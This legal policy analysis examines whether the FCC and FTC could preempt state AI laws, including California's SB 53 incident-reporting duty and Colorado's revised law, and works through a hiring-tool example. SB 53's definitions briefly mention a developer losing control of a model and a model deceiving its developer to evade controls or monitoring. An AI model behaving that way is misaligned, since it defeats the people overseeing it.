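In the wireline proceeding, the FCC took almost nine months to get from its inquiry to a proposed rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) gives the deadline for replies on the proposal as 5 November 2026, more than 13 months after the inquiry began. At that rate, if the FCC opened an inquiry on AI disclosure in December 2026, it would still be collecting comments in January 2028. Going straight to a proposed rule could save most of a year.

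A declaratory ruling would be quicker. The FCC claims the power to declare, on its own initiative, that a category of state laws violates section 253(a). Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, questioned a related claim, that the agency can preempt through general rules, because section 253(d) seems to allow it to act only against individual state requirements. A declaratory ruling would also do less than section 6 envisages, because it could interpret the existing ban on blocking telecommunications service but could not create a disclosure standard.

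The task force could base a preemption claim on an FCC rule once the rule took effect, but the state might be able to challenge the rule in the same case. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts in civil enforcement cases do not have to accept the FCC's interpretation of a statute. If that reasoning extends to a suit by the task force, the government would have to defend the FCC's authority again.

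### What it would take to preempt one duty in SB 53

California's SB 53 requires a "frontier developer" to report a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

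- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

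If the FCC required developers to report the same incidents to it within 30 days, they could still obey California's law by sending one report to the state by day 15 and another to the FCC by day 30. To override California's requirement, the FCC would have to go further. It could forbid developers to disclose an incident to anyone else for the first 30 days, which would make it impossible to meet California's deadline. Or it could declare its own standard exclusive and argue that separate state reports defeat the purpose of a single national system.

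Either version would preempt the California duty only if the FCC had the power to adopt it. Under section 253, the agency would have to show that requiring a report to an emergency office effectively prohibits someone from providing telecommunications service. A phone company that uses another firm's model has no duty to report under the California provision. Even if a phone company trained a frontier model, filing a report would hardly prevent it from offering phone service. California could also invoke the public safety exception in section 253(b). Section 332(c)(7) would not help the FCC, because the duty has nothing to do with the location of wireless equipment. That leaves ancillary authority, but the FCC has no obvious duty under the Communications Act that depends on learning about these incidents.

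SB 53 allows a federal standard to substitute for California's without preemption. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to address catastrophic risk and has incident reporting requirements at least substantially equivalent to California's. Developers may then comply with the federal requirements instead. But an FCC standard would have to be about as demanding as California's to qualify, and Trump's stated aim is a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

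## The FTC's statement on state laws and truthful AI outputs

The FTC is the only one of the three agencies known to have produced the document Trump ordered from it, and only as a draft. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on companies that secretly steer an AI system's outputs away from what users expect. The FTC argued that this can be deceptive even when a company does it to obey a state law, but accepted that a company can avoid deception by disclosing the steering. This makes it very hard to argue that Section 5 of the FTC Act preempts state AI laws, because a company that discloses the steering can usually obey both Section 5 and the state law.

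### A late proposal that binds no one

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had until 11 March to issue the statement and was 16 weeks late. Moriarty (2026), a former adviser to President Biden's FTC chair, Lina Khan, wrote in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, an analysis for Tech Policy Press, that some observers had assumed by then that the idea was dead. The commissioners approved the draft by two votes to none. The FTC (2026) invited comments until 31 July, and Ferguson said these would help it "formulate a final policy".

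The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August. Broadband Breakfast called it a proposed statement on 29 November, so the FTC had probably not issued a final version by early December.

Even a final policy statement would not bind companies or courts. Agencies use policy statements to explain how they plan to use their existing powers, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes them as normally the least binding kind of agency guidance. If the FTC sued an AI company, it would have to prove that the company violated Section 5, not just the policy statement. Sayyed points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (TechFreedom, 2026) that the FTC would need to use the much slower procedure in the Magnuson-Moss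 Act of 1975 to make a binding rule.

### From deception to preemption

The FTC set out its test for deception in 1983. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

To apply this test to AI, the FTC starts from what users expect. It argues that AI companies have "represented explicitly and implicitly" that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Its evidence includes marketing slogans from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, such as "Like an expert in your pocket", and one developer's finding that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI outputs without checking them. The FTC recognizes that users want other things, such as short and clear answers, but it treats accuracy as the default. Consumer Finance Monitor's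 *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the FTC considers the companies' claims material because customers use them to decide which system suits their purposes.

This is thin evidence for a promise made by a whole industry. Sayyed argues that reasonable people don't take such slogans literally. He also argues that the 90% figure shows only that users rely on AI, which they might do even if they expected it to balance accuracy against safety or legality. Under the 1983 test, the FTC needs evidence such as consumer surveys when an implied claim is not clear from the advertisement itself. The FTC has also been wary of inferring promises from silence. Moriarty notes that in a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, it refused to treat a pure omission as deceptive because the concept of deception would then expand "virtually without limits".

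The FTC concludes from the premise about accuracy that a company may deceive users if it designs a system to pursue an aim that users did not ask for and would not expect. Its main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". The company's motive does not matter, so obeying a state law is no excuse. Mistakes caused by the limits of the technology, often called hallucinations, do not count as steering because the company did not design the system to make them.

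Parts of this argument have support outside the FTC. Sayyed agrees that AI companies have no exemption from Section 5, that motive is irrelevant and that hallucinations belong in a separate category. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, accepts that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people increasingly get their information through them. The concern is reasonable, since someone who asks a chatbot about a loan or an illness has an interest in knowing whether its maker designed it to serve some other purpose.

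The theory is also narrower than the FTC's language about ideology suggests. Moriarty explains that it covers companies' claims about their models and does not make a model's statements illegal because of their politics. A company could build a left-leaning chatbot as long as it did not lead users to expect a neutral one.

A company can therefore avoid liability by telling users that its system puts another aim ahead of what they asked for. The FTC wants this disclosure to be prominent and persistent and would not accept a line buried in the terms of service. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) says it is unclear whether a company could simply state that its outputs are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law.

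The last step is preemption. The FTC acknowledges that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law. It then argues that a state law conflicts with Section 5 if it "requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers". That general principle is hard to dispute, but the FTC still has to find a state law that requires such deception.

### The FTC's reading of Colorado's revised law

The FTC points to Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the state's 2024 law. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC cites section 6-1-1707, which it reads as exposing AI companies to liability for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their systems. It predicts that a developer might avoid this liability by reducing accuracy for the sake of "equity", and then hide that it had done so.

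In its announcement, the FTC said that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models. In the draft, in a passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC wrote only that a company "might be tempted" to steer its outputs. Section 7 of the order concerns state laws that "require alterations" to truthful outputs, and a law that only tempts a company to alter its outputs does not fit that description.

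The revised law may also give companies less reason to make such changes than the FTC fears. Moriarty describes it as measuring AI systems against existing federal and state civil rights laws. The law's practical requirements were still unsettled in late October, when business groups were urging Colorado's attorney general to reconsider his proposed rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

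### A hiring tool, with and without disclosure

An example with invented figures shows how the theory would work. Suppose a company sells employers a tool that scores job applicants out of 100, and an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. Of 1,000 applicants under 40, 600 pass. Of 1,000 applicants aged 40 or over, 420 pass. The older group's pass rate is 70% of the younger group's:

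42% ÷ 60% = 0.70

The maker worries about liability under a state discrimination law. It adds ten points to every older applicant's score, and 480 of them now pass. This raises the ratio to 80%, a common rule of thumb in employment law:

48% ÷ 60% = 0.80

This example compares age groups because federal civil rights law already forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex. A state law requiring such an adjustment would conflict with that ban, regardless of the FTC's view on deception.

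Suppose the maker advertises that its scores reflect only how well applicants are likely to do the job, and does not disclose the ten points. If the adjustment makes the scores less accurate, the FTC has a strong case, because the claim is false, a reasonable employer would believe it, and it would matter to an employer choosing between tools. The maker could not defend itself by pointing to the state law. But the FTC would be relying on an explicit advertising claim, so it would not need its broader theory about what all AI companies implicitly promise. The state law would not have required the deception either, because the maker chose what to advertise.

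It is also possible that the adjustment makes the scores more accurate. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general, including those of California, Colorado and New York, objected that a model's outputs are not neutral to begin with. Developers shape them through the choice of training data and later tuning, and the data have biases of their own. (The Republican attorneys general of Tennessee and Utah, who opposed preemption at the FCC, did not sign this letter.)

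Suppose the hiring tool learned from an employer's past decisions, which favored younger people, and that older employees who scored 60 do the job as well as younger ones who scored 70. The original scores were then ten points too low for older applicants, and the adjustment corrects the error. If instead people with equal scores perform equally well whatever their age, the same adjustment makes the tool less accurate. The pass rates of 60% and 42% are consistent with either case. The attorneys general are therefore right that the FTC cannot assume the unadjusted output is truthful, but they go too far in claiming that no adjustment made to comply with discrimination law reduces accuracy.

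EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) dispute the FTC's account of what people expect. EPIC argues that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so a company does not deceive anyone by complying. It cites a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that AI systems used for jobs, loans and housing do not discriminate. The poll measures support for a policy, not what buyers believe about a product. Still, an employer may well assume that a hiring tool's maker has tried to keep it within the law. EPIC's argument is strongest when the maker has made only general claims about quality, and it would not excuse an advertisement promising that scores reflect only likely performance. EPIC also describes the FTC as treating compliance itself as deceptive, but the FTC objects to hidden steering.

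Now suppose the maker drops the false claim and puts a notice above every ranking: "We add ten points to the scores of applicants aged 40 and over to narrow the gap in pass rates." A reasonable employer would no longer be misled, so there is no deception. The maker has still reduced its liability under state law, just as before.

The maker can therefore obey both laws. Obeying both would be impossible only if the state required the adjustment and also either forbade the maker to disclose it or required a false claim about it. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) generally favors uniform federal AI policy, but it told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes obeying both impossible. It contrasted the FTC's theory with *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), in which the Supreme Court found that generic drug makers could not obey both laws because state law required them to change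 their warning labels and federal law prevented them from doing so on their own. No federal law would stop the maker of the hiring tool from posting its notice.

### Whether state laws obstruct Section 5

The FTC could still argue that a state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5 because, as Arnold & Porter suggests, laws like Colorado's may push developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. That would make hidden distortion more likely. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a general-purpose chatbot, because changes made in training can affect answers on thousands of subjects, and a short notice could not describe them all. It is much less persuasive for the hiring tool, whose maker can explain the adjustment in one sentence.

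The legal obstacles are considerable. Sayyed argues that a state law does not obstruct Section 5 just because disclosure is a burden. ICLE points out that state consumer protection laws have long operated alongside the FTC Act, and that courts generally presume Congress did not mean to displace state law in this field. The FTC relied on *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), but that case concerned the Natural Gas Act, which the Supreme Court treated as a comprehensive federal scheme. Section 5, by contrast, is a general ban on deception that leaves plenty of room for state rules.

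The FTC offers little argument for preemption. Moriarty notes that it describes state law as preempted "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal scheme, but does not declare that any particular law conflicts. Ferguson may have had his own doubts, since he called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

### Free speech limits on the FTC

The First Amendment could also restrict how the FTC uses its theory. ICLE argues that developers exercise editorial judgment when they select training data and set rules for outputs. It cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about what to show in its main feeds as protected expression. The Court has not ruled on whether AI training and outputs receive the same protection. On ICLE's view, the FTC may police false advertising but may not decide whether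 a chatbot's answers are true or balanced. The digital rights group EFF (2026), in a joint comment with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, similarly objected that the FTC would judge which outputs are accurate enough.

Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That would be a good argument in the hiring case, where the FTC could compare an advertisement with what the tool does. It is weaker for a chatbot's account of a disputed historical question, because the FTC might have to decide what an undistorted answer looks like before it could show that the company had distorted the chatbot's answer.

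Sayyed adds that the FTC applies its principle selectively. The FTC's examples of improper steering involve aims such as equity, while a footnote exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. An unexpected refusal also steers users away from what they asked for. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees a pattern because the FTC made a similar argument in February 2026, when it warned Apple News about its selection of stories.

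ICLE's objection that AI companies already warn users about mistakes is less convincing. OpenAI, for example, states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". But such a warning does not tell users that a company has deliberately given its system an aim other than accuracy, which is the FTC's concern.

### What the task force could do with the statement in a brief

The task force could cite the statement as the FTC's view that hidden steering violates Section 5 and that a state law does not excuse it. A final version would carry more weight than a draft. An AI company could make the same argument in its defense if a state sued it. Both the task force and the company would need evidence that the state law left the company no honest way to comply, for example because it required the company to alter outputs and forbade it to disclose the changes.

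A judge might give the FTC's opinion on preemption little weight. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its approval of drug labels preempted lawsuits under state law. The FDA had announced that view without first inviting comments. The task force could point out that the FTC did invite comments. But courts also consider how thorough and persuasive an agency's reasoning is, and the FTC's discussion of preemption is very short.

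The statement is not one of the "existing Federal regulations" that the task force can cite under section 3 of the order, so any preemption would have to come from Section 5 of the FTC Act. The preemption theory is also of little use against the transparency duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which do not require a company to change a model's outputs or mislead anyone about them.

A footnote in the draft may be more useful to the task force than the section on preemption. In that footnote, the FTC wrote that a law restricting truthful speech because it might lead someone else to discriminate "would not survive First Amendment scrutiny", but did not pursue the issue because it was separate from Section 5. Sayyed also thinks the First Amendment is the right basis for challenging a state law that forces changes to expressive outputs. The task force could make that argument without the FTC, but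 persuading a court that AI outputs are protected speech would also strengthen AI companies' defense against the FTC.
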